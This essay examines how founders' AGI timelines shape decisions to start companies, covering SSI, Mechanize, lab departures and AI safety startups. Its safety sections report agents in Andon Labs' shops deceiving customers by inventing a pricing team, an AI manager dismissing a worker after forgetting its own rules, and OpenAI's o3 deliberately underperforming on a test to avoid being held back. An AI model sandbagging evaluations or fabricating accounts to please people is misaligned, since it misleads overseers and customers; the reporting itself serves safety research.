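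A founder can reduce the risk by selling some shares to investors in a later funding round, or by accepting a modest early offer for the whole company. For the person with $100,000 who values every doubling equally, the first $1 million from a company provides 45% of the benefit of the full $20 million, so either sale is worth a great deal to someone who really fears the underclass. Holding out for a billion-dollar exit makes more sense for founders without that fear.

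## Three companies founded on different timelines

Ilya Sutskever turned down a chance to sell his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), when it was a year old and investors valued it at $32 billion. SSI plans to make only one product, a safe superintelligence. Most founders worry that AGI could arrive before they get paid, but Sutskever hopes to sell something like AGI.

Two other founders have publicly indicated roughly how much time they thought they had. Ege Erdil's median forecast for the automation of all remote work was 2045, and he co-founded Mechanize in 2025 to make it happen sooner. Gabriel Petersson left OpenAI in June 2026, saying he had "one last product" to build before AGI, and released a desktop app called Energy in August.

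### Safe Superintelligence's funding and the offer from Meta

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. On SSI's website, they called superintelligence "within reach", without giving a date, and promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". Fortune (2024) contrasted this with OpenAI, which had added a for-profit company under a non-profit board, a convoluted arrangement that Altman thought it needed to keep everyone's support.

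For a company like this, the main danger is that a rival builds superintelligence first. Suppose SSI working alone would need a median of ten years, its rivals together would need five, and each side's chance of success is the same every year. SSI then has a one in three chance of getting there first. If a breakthrough available to everyone halves both medians, that chance stays the same. If only the rivals' median halves, it falls to one in five. Evidence that other labs' methods are working is therefore bad for SSI, but a short timeline isn't bad in itself.

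Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation and $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). If those valuations include the new money, the two rounds sold 20% and about 6% of the company, leaving its original owners with 75%. The owners of an ordinary startup that sold a fifth of the company in each of two rounds would have about 64% left, and would have raised far less. Alphabet and Nvidia invested in SSI in 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*, and Alphabet's cloud business agreed to sell SSI access to Alphabet's AI chips.

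Meta then tried to buy the company. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that he had refused but that Gross "in some sense said yes" by joining Meta, which gave Gross a lot of money he could use soon. Gross left on 29 June 2025, and Calcalist reported that Meta had also hired his investment partner, Nat Friedman. Sutskever became chief executive and wrote, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do," in a message to his staff and investors posted in SSI's *Updates* (2025).

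If Meta offered about $32 billion for SSI, a founder who cared only about money should have sold unless SSI's chance of success, multiplied by its value if it succeeded, was higher than the offer. With a 5% chance of success, that value would have to be more than $640 billion, which is conceivable, since OpenAI was worth $852 billion a year later. But Sutskever also wants to influence how superintelligence turns out, and he couldn't have kept control of that after a sale.

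Gross may have preferred a large certain sum to a larger uncertain one, so his choice doesn't show that he had lost faith in the research. Sutskever said nobody else at SSI went to Meta. Still, two founders with the same inside knowledge made opposite decisions.

### Sutskever's timeline and his doubts about the plan

Patel asked Sutskever, the founder of a company devoted to superintelligence, how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a human and then becomes superhuman. Sutskever said "5 to 20" years, which means late 2030 to late 2045. The late end of that range reaches Erdil's median, and the early end is later than Lifland and his co-authors now expect.

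Sutskever's estimate depends on his view that today's methods will keep improving for a while and then "peter out". He thinks people learn far more reliably than AI models, and that nobody yet knows how to build a machine that learns as reliably. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when labs mostly made the same kind of model bigger, and expected a new age of research from 2026.

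Progress at the large labs sped up the following year, contrary to what this view would suggest. Sutskever never said the current approach would stop working within a year, so he could still be right. But if it keeps working for several more years, SSI's rivals may not need the discovery SSI is looking for.

Patel also asked how SSI could recognise a good idea with so little computing power. Sutskever replied that other labs spend much of their money on running models for customers, and on the engineers and salespeople a product requires. Important ideas have also needed little hardware. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 of the chips available in 2017. Patel objected that OpenAI, by public estimates, was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total.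 Sutskever thought the larger labs divided their computing power among too many projects.

Asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he said "Maybe." He liked being free from market competition, which forces labs into difficult trade-offs. But he might release something earlier if superintelligence turned out to be far away. He had also come to think that people can't really imagine powerful AI until they see it, so he saw value in showing it to them. Even if SSI did go straight to superintelligence, he expected to release it gradually. He compared such a system to a very bright 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it.

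Money is one reason this plan would be harder to sustain on a long timeline. SSI has raised about $8 billion, which is $1.6 billion a year over five years but only $400 million a year over 20. A company with a product could cover some of its costs from sales. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer would reveal itself once the research was further along.

### SSI's position in late 2026

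The largest part of that $8 billion came in July 2026. NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and that access to its newest chips would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. Neither company disclosed the amount, but Bloomberg put it at $5 billion, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Invests Reported $5B in Ilya Sutskever’s SSI*. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up", which fits his earlier argument that a lab can test an idea with relatively little computing power but needs far more to build the best system with it.

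Nvidia saw some of SSI's secret research before investing $5 billion, which counts in SSI's favour. But Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that SSI will probably spend the money on Nvidia's processors. If SSI spent all of it that way, and the processors cost Nvidia $2 billion to make, Nvidia would in effect have paid $2 billion for its shares. It could justify that with much less confidence in SSI than an investor who paid the full $5 billion.

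Globes also reported in August that some investors were pressing for a product, and that one of them, Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides, expected SSI's first model within days. By 25 November, 29 months after its founding, SSI had about 50 employees and had not published a model, product or paper.

FutureSearch gives SSI a 3% chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026, down from 38% in August, and 5% in a separate analysis (FutureSearch, 2026). The most likely outcome in its longer forecast, at 40%, is that SSI will still have shown nothing by the end of 2028. FutureSearch expects SSI to have a model as good as the leading labs' around June 2030, possibly without releasing it. The forecast is partly based on Sutskever's openness to a gradual release, which FutureSearch dates to July 2026. He expressed it eight months earlier, before the Nvidia deal, so it isn't a recent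 sign that a launch is near. In the July announcement, SSI still called itself a "straight-shot" lab.

Nobody outside SSI can tell whether its two and a half years of silence mean the research is going badly. SSI promised silence from the start, and a lab that had made a great discovery would have good reason to hide it. Sutskever told Patel that when one company succeeds, others learn that something different is possible, even if they don't learn how. He also expects several labs to build very powerful AIs at roughly the same time and then specialise in different kinds of work. If so, SSI could be second to build one and still have a valuable business.

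### Why Mechanize's founders want to speed up automation

Erdil founded Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, who had worked with him at Epoch AI. Besiroglu also co-wrote the study of how long an AI training run should last. When they announced the company in April 2025, they said they wanted to enable the full automation of the economy.

Mechanize sells AI labs simulated workplaces where models practise. For example, a model might receive a large program, a description of a fault and the tools a human programmer would use. It tries to fix the fault, an automatic test scores the result, and the lab adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Repeating this on many tasks should teach the model to do more of the job. Designing good tasks, with scoring that a model can't cheat, takes a lot of skilled human work.

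The founders' reasons were partly commercial. They estimated that American workers earn about $18 trillion a year and workers worldwide about $60 trillion, so even a small part in replacing that labour could be worth a great deal. They also expected automation to make people much richer, and have argued that it is inevitable and that society can only choose how soon it happens.

Mechanize's founders have long timelines, which weaken the usual objection to starting a company, that AGI will arrive before the exit. If the median time to AGI is 20 years, a company with a ten-year horizon has a 71% chance of reaching its exit first. Although Mechanize aims to automate all work, it can earn money before then because labs will pay for better training tasks at every stage.

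Erdil's long timeline also fits Mechanize's product because the assumption behind his forecast would give the company a large market. If AI can learn most jobs only by practising the tasks involved, automation will take decades and labs will need a huge number of simulated workplaces along the way. If models instead become good at research and quickly work out how to do everything else, automation will come soon and labs will have much less use for workplaces designed by people.

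As a rough calculation, if Mechanize shortened a 20-year path to full automation by even 1%, automation would be complete about two and a half months sooner. American workers earn $3.6 trillion in that time. They would lose that income unless someone compensated them, though employers would save much of it. The launch also upset some people who had valued Epoch as a neutral source of forecasts. Anyone who thinks society needs more time to prepare for AGI has a reason to object to the company's purpose.

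Erdil has since moved his forecast earlier. In the November 2026 debate with Kokotajlo, his median for full automation was 2040. That is a shift of five years in less than two years if he meant the same thing as before, and a larger one if he now included physical work. Forethought noted that Erdil's estimates had already become shorter between 2023 and early 2026, while Kokotajlo's had become longer.

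Under the same simple model, Erdil's new median gives a company founded now about a 60% chance of a ten-year exit before full automation. His change of mind doesn't undermine the decision to found Mechanize, since those odds are still better than even, but it does mean the market for training tasks could disappear sooner than he expected. AI could also learn to design the tasks itself long before it can do every job.

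The company's first backers included Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and Gross, who was running SSI at the time. SSI hoped to build superintelligence directly, while the founders of the company Gross was backing expected full automation to take decades. An investor can bet on both forecasts, since each company could do well if the other's founders are wrong, but a founder has to commit most of a career to one of them.

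### Energy and the last product before AGI

Petersson released Energy about two months after leaving OpenAI. Almost anyone can expect to finish a two-month project before AGI arrives. Even with a median of two years to AGI, the chance is 94%, compared with 3% for reaching an exit ten years away.

His remark about one last product is therefore weaker evidence of his timeline than it seems. He placed the product before AGI but gave no date, and an app released in August 2026 would have preceded AGI on nearly every forecast. The remark is also good publicity for a new app. Leaving a well-paid job at OpenAI is stronger evidence that he meant it, though he could have had other reasons to leave.

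A simple app can also make sense for someone with a very short timeline because it can pay its founder every year rather than only at an exit. Suppose one business would earn the same profit every year for ten years, while another would pay its founder the same total at an exit in year ten. Both become worthless when AGI arrives. If the median time to AGI is two years, the first keeps 28% of its value and the second keeps 3%. A steady salary would also keep 28%, because it too pays until AGI arrives. If Petersson charges for Energy and owns most of it, he doesn't need anyone to buy the company.

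A desktop app probably has a low r, since a capable AI could eventually produce a similar one on request. That is a reason to release it quickly and not spend years on features. A person who leaves a lab to build an app will often be competing with that lab, which is working on something similar with more money and earlier access to its own models.

Energy has been out for less than four months, so even excellent sales wouldn't show that people will keep using it for years. But if its founder expects AGI soon, he may not need them to, because he can count one good year as a success. For a founder with venture investors, one good year would be a poor result.

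### What lab staff give up when they leave

A founder who leaves a frontier lab loses the salary, any shares that haven't vested and whatever the lab would have granted later. Shares that have already vested aren't part of the opportunity cost.

These sums can be very large. OpenAI completed a $7 billion purchase of its employees' shares in August 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *Brad Lightcap is leaving OpenAI after eight years to start something new*. *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) cites two former employees as saying that many people, including some outside the leadership, had made about $10 million each from such purchases. The August purchase could have paid that amount to 700 people.

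Staff who have already made $10 million can afford to take a risk. Suppose an employee could either stay at a lab for four years and receive another $6 million, or found a company with some chance of paying them $50 million over the same period. If the company failed, they would have only their earlier savings. The table shows the chance of success that makes the two choices equally good, ignoring AGI.

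| What the person cares about | Existing wealth | Chance of $50 million needed to prefer founding |
|---|---|---|
| Average wealth | Any amount | 12% |
| Every doubling is equally valuable | $100,000 | 66% |
| Every doubling is equally valuable | $10 million | 26% |
| Every doubling is equally valuable | $100 million | 14% |

The payouts that attract people to lab jobs also make it easier for employees who have received them to leave. A new employee with little saved has much more reason to stay for the next few years than a colleague who has already been paid out, even if both expect AGI at the same time.

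How AGI changes this comparison depends on vesting. With a median of five years, the break-even r of about 0.69 for an offer paid half in shares applies only if the founder would lose those shares by leaving. If the founder already owns all the shares they were going to get, they give up only the salary, and the required r falls back to about 0.39. Labs keep granting new shares to people they want to retain, so most senior employees are somewhere between these two cases.

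Leaving also means giving up things that are hard to put a dollar value on, such as colleagues, computing power and the chance to work with unreleased models. Someone who thinks AGI will be the most important event of their lifetime may care more about being where it is developed than about the money.

Leaving a lab for a startup isn't always final. Barret Zoph left OpenAI in late 2024 for Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had founded. He went back to OpenAI in early 2026 and left again five months later (Forlini). Founding a company is less risky for people whose old lab would take them back, though not every former employee will have that option.

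### Why people leave a lab that may be close to AGI

Within about a week in August 2024, three senior people left OpenAI or announced a long break. The developer Benjamin De Kraker asked why anyone would "jump ship" if they owned shares in a company that was going to build AGI within a year or two. Creative Collaboration's *Major shifts at OpenAI spark skepticism about impending AGI timelines* (2024) describes the departures as a reason for some people to doubt that AGI was near.

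This argument has some merit, but less than it appears to. Suppose half of a lab's senior staff expect AGI within two years. If 8% of the doubters and 5% of the believers leave in a given year, learning that someone has left should lower an outsider's estimate of the chance that the person is a believer from 50% to 38%. That drop is real, but too small to conclude that the person has stopped believing in AGI.

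Many of those who left OpenAI in 2024 kept working on AGI elsewhere. John Schulman, one of its co-founders, joined Anthropic to do more hands-on alignment research, and Jan Leike had made the same move in May. Sutskever founded SSI. People who expect AGI soon have an especially strong reason to want it built the way they think best. Greg Brockman, who took the long break, returned to OpenAI and, two years later, welcomed the world to the AGI era.

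Some people left because they thought AGI was close. Windows Central reports one former employee's view that OpenAI might be near AGI but wasn't ready to handle it. The team working on controlling superintelligence had lost almost half its members. For people worried that OpenAI wasn't ready, a shorter timeline made staying harder to justify, even though it made their shares more valuable.

Brad Lightcap's exit from OpenAI in August 2026 is a useful test of De Kraker's question because so much money was involved. Lightcap had spent eight years at the company, four of them as chief operating officer. He announced his departure one day after the share purchase closed, while OpenAI was preparing to go public at a valuation that could exceed $1 trillion. He wrote that "mission success feels within sight", and that the world would need to get "a few important new things" right in the next period.

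Lightcap seems to have thought that OpenAI could finish its task without him and that he could do more good elsewhere. Unless he was only being polite about his old employer, doubt about AGI doesn't explain his departure well. He may also have left because his role had changed. In April, OpenAI had given most of his commercial responsibilities to another executive and moved him to special projects. Many people would look for something new after that, whatever they thought about AGI.

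The timing also suggests that money made it easier for Lightcap to leave. If his shares vested over the usual four years, he has long owned most of those he received early on. The Next Web remarks that executives usually have a reason for leaving a company that is about to list its shares, but Lightcap gives up only new grants and whatever hadn't vested. If the listing values OpenAI at $1 trillion, the shares he kept will be worth about 17% more than in August.

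Lightcap was the ninth senior person to leave OpenAI since the spring, by The Next Web's count. Two of the nine had health reasons that the company had made public, so a single belief about AGI can't explain all of these decisions.

Jeff Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, shows how much a founder's reputation can reduce what they give up by leaving a job. In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had raised $1.2 billion in a seed round led by Radical Ventures (relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*). Dean founded it with other former senior Google employees to speed up science with AI. It already has 43 staff, so it has raised about $28 million per employee. It could pay everyone $1 million a year for ten years with 36% of the money, though it will probably spend much more on computing power.

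With that much funding, investors cover most of the opportunity cost. Dean can offer his colleagues good salaries as well as a large stake in a young company, and nobody needs to live on savings while waiting for revenue. He can also choose what to work on, which he could do only partly at Google. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' profits. This suggests its founders want more than a quick exit, but it isn't evidence of when they expect AGI.

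Few people can raise $1.2 billion before they have a product, so for most lab employees who want to found a company, savings from vested shares are probably the more important kind of security. Autonomy is harder to assess because nearly every founder wants it and it doesn't appear in financial records. But it explains why someone might leave even for slightly less money, and why Sutskever turned Meta down, better than a financial calculation does.

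### Whether timelines predict who starts a company

The people behind these three companies had very different expectations, and all of them became founders.

| | SSI | Mechanize | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's stated expectation | Human-like learner in 5 to 20 years | All remote work automated by about 2045 | Time for one last product before AGI |
| Product | Superintelligence | Training tasks for AI labs | Desktop app |
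| Can it earn money before AGI? | Only if it changes its plan | Yes | Yes |
| Main danger if AGI comes sooner | A rival builds it first | Labs stop needing the tasks | People can generate their own apps |

These founders provide little evidence about whether short timelines discourage or encourage starting a company, because the group includes no one who considered it and decided against it. Perhaps many of Petersson's former colleagues agreed with him about AGI and stayed at OpenAI for that reason. Sutskever and Gross had access to the same research at SSI, but only Sutskever stayed, which suggests that personal circumstances can outweigh forecasts.

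Timelines are slightly better at predicting what people founded. Petersson chose something he could release within weeks, and Erdil chose a business that would benefit from a long transition. SSI fits this pattern less well. A founder who thinks superintelligence may be 20 years away would normally want some revenue before then, and Sutskever admits that a long wait would be a reason to change the plan.

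Founders' beliefs about *how* AI will improve seem to explain their choice of company better than when they expect AGI. Sutskever thinks current methods will stop producing improvements, so he started a laboratory to find new ones. Erdil and his co-founders think AI will need a lot of practice at particular jobs, so they sell that practice. Either man could move his median forecast for AGI by five years without changing the product, but evidence against his view of how AI will improve would threaten the whole company.

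Researchers could test whether timelines affect who starts a company by asking a large group of lab employees when they expect AGI and how much of their wealth has vested, then tracking who leaves to start one over the next few years. They could also compare departures in the months before and after each large purchase of employees' shares. If people with short and long timelines leave at similar rates, but both groups leave much more often after a payout, then money influences the decision more than timelines do.

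## Founding organisations to make AI safer before AGI arrives

Founders who want to influence how AGI turns out need to become useful before it arrives. Their horizon is the time from starting the organisation to its first result that changes what an AI company, a government or other researchers do. The table shows the chance of reaching that result before AGI if the yearly chance of AGI is constant.

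| Time to first useful result | Median of 1.2 years | Median of 5 years | Median of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 75% | 93% | 97% |
| 2 years | 31% | 76% | 87% |
| 5 years | 6% | 50% | 71% |

A median forecast of 1.2 years puts AGI in early 2028. If the median is five years, an organisation that needs two years to have an effect will probably be in time. Safe Superintelligence wants to build the decisive AI itself, but most safety organisations study or try to constrain AI that others build, so they can start much sooner.

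### Why Lukas Petersson chose a startup over a lab

Lukas Petersson (not Gabriel Petersson, who built Energy) co-founded Andon Labs, which lets AI agents run small businesses and studies what goes wrong. He explains why in *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, an essay based on a talk. He thinks AGI within five years is likely enough that he should act as if it will happen. He doesn't give a probability, and he admits that he may believe this partly because he wants to be someone who believes it.

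Petersson thinks technical people who care about safety should resist the temptation to join a big lab. He writes that startups are more fun and have more *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happens with a person's work and what would have happened without it. Suppose a lab's first choice for a job would do work worth 10 units and the runner-up would do 9. The first choice adds only 1 unit by accepting. A startup with a one-in-five chance of doing work worth 10 units adds 2 on average, as long as nobody else would have done it. If a lab would have built the same thing six months later, the startup adds only the benefit of having it six months sooner.

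He also thinks safety can be a business. As AI causes more problems, people will pay to have them solved, and venture capital exists to fund companies whose market is still small. When he tried to hire, he found far more researchers and philosophers in the field than people who build things.

Petersson went to Y Combinator straight from college. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* lists the company as founded in 2023 and part of the winter 2024 batch. The company's first idea failed, but three weeks after changing direction it had revenue, largely because people in the AI safety community had introduced it to a customer. Its second big customer came through Y Combinator. When Petersson wrote the essay, the company still hadn't quite settled on a product.

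Most of his customers were researchers, whom he liked and understood, but there aren't many of them and few have much money. His answer is to charge more, since a customer with no alternative supplier will negotiate before walking away. That may sustain a small company, but it doesn't create the enormous market that venture investors usually want.

### What Andon Labs has done since

The company's first widely used result came in February 2025, when *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how well language models could run a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, such as ordering stock or setting a price, but the models' performance often deteriorated over a long run. The test measures whether an agent can keep pursuing a goal sensibly for a long time, which affects both how useful it is and how dangerous it could be.

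Andon Labs then tried real vending machines. By August 2025 it had installed seven in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, and they had sold over $14,000 of goods, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. When Petersson asked another who made sure that prices were fair, it invented a four-person pricing team and named its members. Most of the deception was similar, with the agent making something up to please a customer. The company found no agent that resisted a shutdown or sought more power than its business needed.

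In April 2026 the company opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, with AI agents as managers and people doing the physical work. In June, Petersson told Fortune that he didn't think people could run a vending machine much better than AI now does, and that AIs would be smarter than humans within two or three years (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He estimated that AI would be able to replace a company like Walmart in about two years, and one in health care in five.

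The shops have done badly so far. Mona, the AI that manages the café, spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget in about a month and took in $5,700. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Some of the spending was on setup, but the café was still unprofitable in November. On most days it had fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days the model's fees matched or exceeded revenue, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). Many new cafés with human managers also lose money, and Andon Labs has no human-run café for comparison.

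In August, Luna, the AI manager of the San Francisco shop, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten its own written lateness policy (Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. The shop is certainly good advertising, and in September the company announced that it was opening its platform to others, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). But a shop that loses money can still be good safety research if it exposes faults, such as an agent forgetting its own rules for dismissing people, before companies put similar agents in charge of more important things.

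Andon Labs therefore needed between one and two years to produce a result that other researchers took up. *AutoVend* (2026) lists Vending-Bench among the tests of whether an agent can run a business over a long period. Newer tests cover supermarkets and online stores. Vending-Bench has influenced research, but a change in how a lab trains or releases a model would be stronger evidence that Andon Labs had made AI safer. Developers can also use the same tests to build agents that make more money.

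### Apollo Research and the case for more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research in 2023 to test AI models for deception, and soon afterwards argued that the field needed many more organisations, though he acknowledged his bias. He thought most people should normally join an existing organisation and learn from its staff, but that AI safety was an exception because it was turning away too many good people. He guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable candidates as places. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one included those who would need half a year and decent mentoring.

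Timelines were central to Hobbhahn's argument. He estimated that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment, compared with about 130,000 on the Manhattan Project and 400,000 on the Apollo programme. If alignment is about as hard as those projects, the field has to grow roughly a thousandfold. If AGI arrives around 2040, that requires tenfold growth every five years, or 58% a year. Hobbhahn expected AGI by 2033 or earlier and preferred to plan for tenfold growth every two years, or more than triple each year. He doubted that existing organisations could absorb people that fast.

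One reader replied that large organisations usually grow by about the same percentage as small ones. If both grow by half, an organisation of 100 adds 50 people while one of four adds two. Someone able to found an organisation might therefore do more good as a senior manager in an existing one. Hobbhahn answered that this doesn't work for people with research plans that no existing organisation wants to pursue.

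Funding was another obstacle. Ajeya Cotra was then the only person at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, who worked mainly on grants for technical safety research. She said the foundation set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's research or training, because new organisations with inexperienced founders often ran into problems.

Apollo became useful quickly. A little over two years after it began, it and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 had deliberately done badly on a test when a good score might have kept the model from being released. In *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, mhdempsey uses this result to argue that models are getting better at noticing tests and changing their behaviour. Apollo had access to a leading lab's model and produced a finding the lab was willing to publish, which is closer to what a safety founder wants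 than many citations.

### Two startups that better models overtook

In early 2021, Søren Elverlin began to expect AGI sooner and prepared to leave a comfortable software job. Elverlin (2023) recounts in *Retrospective* that his startup, AISafety.com, planned to use OpenAI's GPT-3 to automate companies' office procedures in exchange for data for alignment research. He gave it a 20% chance of success, put in about $55,000 of his own money and took no salary. He kept the startup quiet for fear of speeding up AI, which made it much harder to find customers and funding.

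Elverlin's research question came from a weakness in GPT-3. If a company couldn't quite meet a customer's delivery date, a human employee would bend the rules for a very profitable order, but GPT-3 kept to the procedure. He thought this might reveal a general inability to reason strategically, which would affect how soon language models became dangerous.

Then GPT-4 arrived, and Elverlin's experiments suggested that GPT-3 had not been capable enough. Microsoft was also preparing to build language models into Office, which would compete with his product. His one important customer, which had been paying $1,300 a month for a preliminary project, started its own rival project. Elverlin closed the business in April 2023, after 18 months. He blames the rapid progress of language models along with the usual difficulties of startups. One reader suggested that he could have done the customer's work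 by hand at first to test whether anyone would buy the service. Elverlin agreed that this might have let him fail sooner, which he would have liked.

Coordinal Research had a similar experience a few years later. Its founder wanted to build a platform where safety researchers could describe an experiment and have AI agents run it. The company raised $125,000 and went through two co-founder splits. Coding tools such as Claude Code kept gaining features that Coordinal had already built. In early 2026, the founder spent about $30,000 on computing and nearly tripled the system's score on a test of AI research engineering in one month, but newer models soon matched that score without Coordinal's system.

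Its founder concluded that labs build most safety tools of this kind anyway, and faster than an outsider can. This seriously weakens Petersson's argument about counterfactual impact, at least for tools. The founder also regretted not running the impressive experiments six to ten months earlier, and thought a small grant could do harm by giving founders enough money to keep going but too little to finish anything.

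Better models, still short of AGI, ended both companies by making their work obsolete. Vending-Bench and Apollo's tests have lasted longer because researchers can run them again on each new model, and a better model makes the results more interesting. Elverlin was studying a weakness of one particular model, so his question no longer mattered when the next model didn't have it. AISafety.com survives as a directory of the field, with two paid staff and about $100,000 a year in funding, and Elverlin is still involved.

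### The dispute over founders

Ryan Kidd helps run MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, published in late 2025, he argues that the field gives researchers and prolific writers more status than it gives people who build organisations, and that this pushes would-be founders elsewhere. He declares a conflict of interest because he is a founder himself. He estimates that the number of people doing safety research grows by about 25% a year, while applications to mentor at MATS grow by 50%. At 25% a year, the field would take about ten years to grow tenfold, whereas Hobbhahn wanted it to do so in two.

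Kidd's most detailed critic also wants more organisations but thinks growing the field is the wrong reason to start them. Anyone who just wants more people working on safety could help an existing lab hire them. In an ordinary market, a founder with poor judgement soon runs out of customers, but a safety organisation can keep raising money while doing useless work, so its founder needs an unusually good understanding of the problem. The critic expects most young people who follow Kidd's advice to end up selling training tasks to labs, as Mechanize does. Kidd knew of only two such companies with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought were helping. The critic replied that selling training tasks had only just become very profitable.

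They also disagree about whether MATS participants have improved. Kidd points out that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings of its researchers have risen. His critic thinks the typical participant has become worse at the things that matter, even if better at machine learning. The acceptance rate doesn't settle this, because it would also fall if the programme attracted many people who mainly wanted a well-paid job at a lab. The higher ratings are better evidence, but MATS has also changed its mentors, and the newer ones may be looking for different skills. The critic offered to let a trusted panel judge in five years how Kidd's favourite organisations had turned out. If the median timeline for AGI is five years, there is an even chance that AGI will arrive before the panel judges them.

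Another reply to Kidd was that founders of safety organisations should be cautious. Venture investors like founders who take big risks because an investor can't lose more than the money they put in, but a safety organisation can do as much harm as good, for example by starting a race or discrediting a sensible policy. Petersson leans the other way. He writes that impact is magnitude times direction, and thinks some people worry so much about direction that they never do anything large.

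Suppose a small organisation will certainly do 1 unit of good, while a large one will do either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm. The large one is better on average only if its chance of doing good is above 55%. At even odds, its average benefit to the world is zero, but an investor who would gain 10 units from success and lose only 1 from failure would expect to make 4.5. Founders who copy their investors' attitude to risk will therefore take some bets that are bad for everyone else. Kidd accepts part of this, but he thinks most safety startups would find it hard to do much harm when so many people are already working to advance AI. His exceptions include new frontier labs, and perhaps Mechanize.

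### Whether safety startups speed up AI

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argues for startups in particular because they can raise venture capital that charities could not, and they learn from customers whether they have solved a problem. It adds that a successful startup creates wealthy people who may fund other startups. AE Studio advises people thinking of joining a lab's safety team to consider building the most ambitious safety company they can, though it expects most of these companies to fail.

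The main objection to founding AI safety companies is that a company with products to sell will find ways to make AI more useful, which brings AGI closer. AE Studio replies that far more people already work on advancing AI, so a few safety startups would have little effect on its pace. One co-author guesses that when safety-minded people hold back for this reason, they slow AI by at most 5% and probably halve progress on safety.

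On those numbers, holding back does far more harm than good. If AGI would otherwise be five years away, holding back delays it by about three months, but cuts the safety work done before it arrives from five years' worth at the normal pace to 2.6. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the second guess, about how much holding back slows safety research. If it slowed the research by only 5%, the extra three months would make up for the loss exactly, and governments would have three more months to prepare. The slowdown is probably close to zero for someone with a good safety project that doesn't improve AI, and very large for someone whose only good idea does.

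Investors may also want something different from what founders want to build. Coordinal's founder and others on the same accelerator programme found that most of the safety work they could raise venture capital for was security software. A reader of AE Studio's case thought the most likely exit was a sale to a lab that urgently needed alignment experts within three to five years. But a startup hoping for that sale has a reason to keep its discoveries secret, even if publishing them might do more good. Some people therefore recommend registering as a public benefit corporation, as Discovery Loop did.

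### Advice for people who have months

Nikola Jurković, who warned students that AI could cut their careers short, has since given advice for much shorter timelines. He thinks the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028 if there is no deliberate slowdown. If the leading company hasn't solved alignment by the time AI is rapidly improving itself, avoiding a catastrophe would often require a pause or drastic slowdown within the next 6 to 12 months.

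He therefore recommends work that could produce results within that time. People without technical skills could persuade labs to slow down voluntarily, lobby California for a law or executive order, or prepare to lobby the federal government if a serious AI incident creates an opportunity. Technical people outside the labs could measure how far AI has automated AI research, which a pause would require, or investigate incidents from inside the companies. He thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are working on things that will take too long.

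This is mostly an argument against founding an organisation. Coordinal's founder described grant decisions that took six months, so a new organisation that depended on grants could use up half of Jurković's window before it hired anyone. Founding might still work for a few people with their own money who want to run a single campaign. California also shows the value of starting earlier. Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode in 2020 and leads it, told 80,000 Hours that the real benefit of recent AI laws in California and New York was that those states could now "activate on short timelines" if the federal government did nothing. Somebody who wants to influence California by next summer would probably do better to join Encode than to start a similar group.

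Founders of safety organisations may face a deadline other than AGI. In early 2026, the investor mhdempsey said AI safety had about twelve months to become part of how the industry does business. After that, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably be answering to stock-market investors, and their safety researchers would be easier to replace with AI. He wants safety built into certification, service contracts and liability for accidents, where it would survive because customers need it. A startup could sell some of those things, but twelve months is very little time to become an industry standard.

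### Choosing which timeline to plan for

Jurković's advice assumes that people should focus on the case where AGI comes very soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this. It compares three possible dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, the end of 2035 and the end of 2045. It recommends multiplying the probability of each date by its *leverage*, the good a person could do if that date turned out to be right.

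The leverage of someone trying to prevent an AI takeover depends on how much they can lower its chance and how good the future would be without one. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator or a war then ruins the future anyway. Two rough estimates from Forethought put the value of a future without a takeover about 30% to 50% higher if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. If automation comes in 2045, they put the value about the same as for 2027 or lower, because authoritarian governments may have more influence by then.

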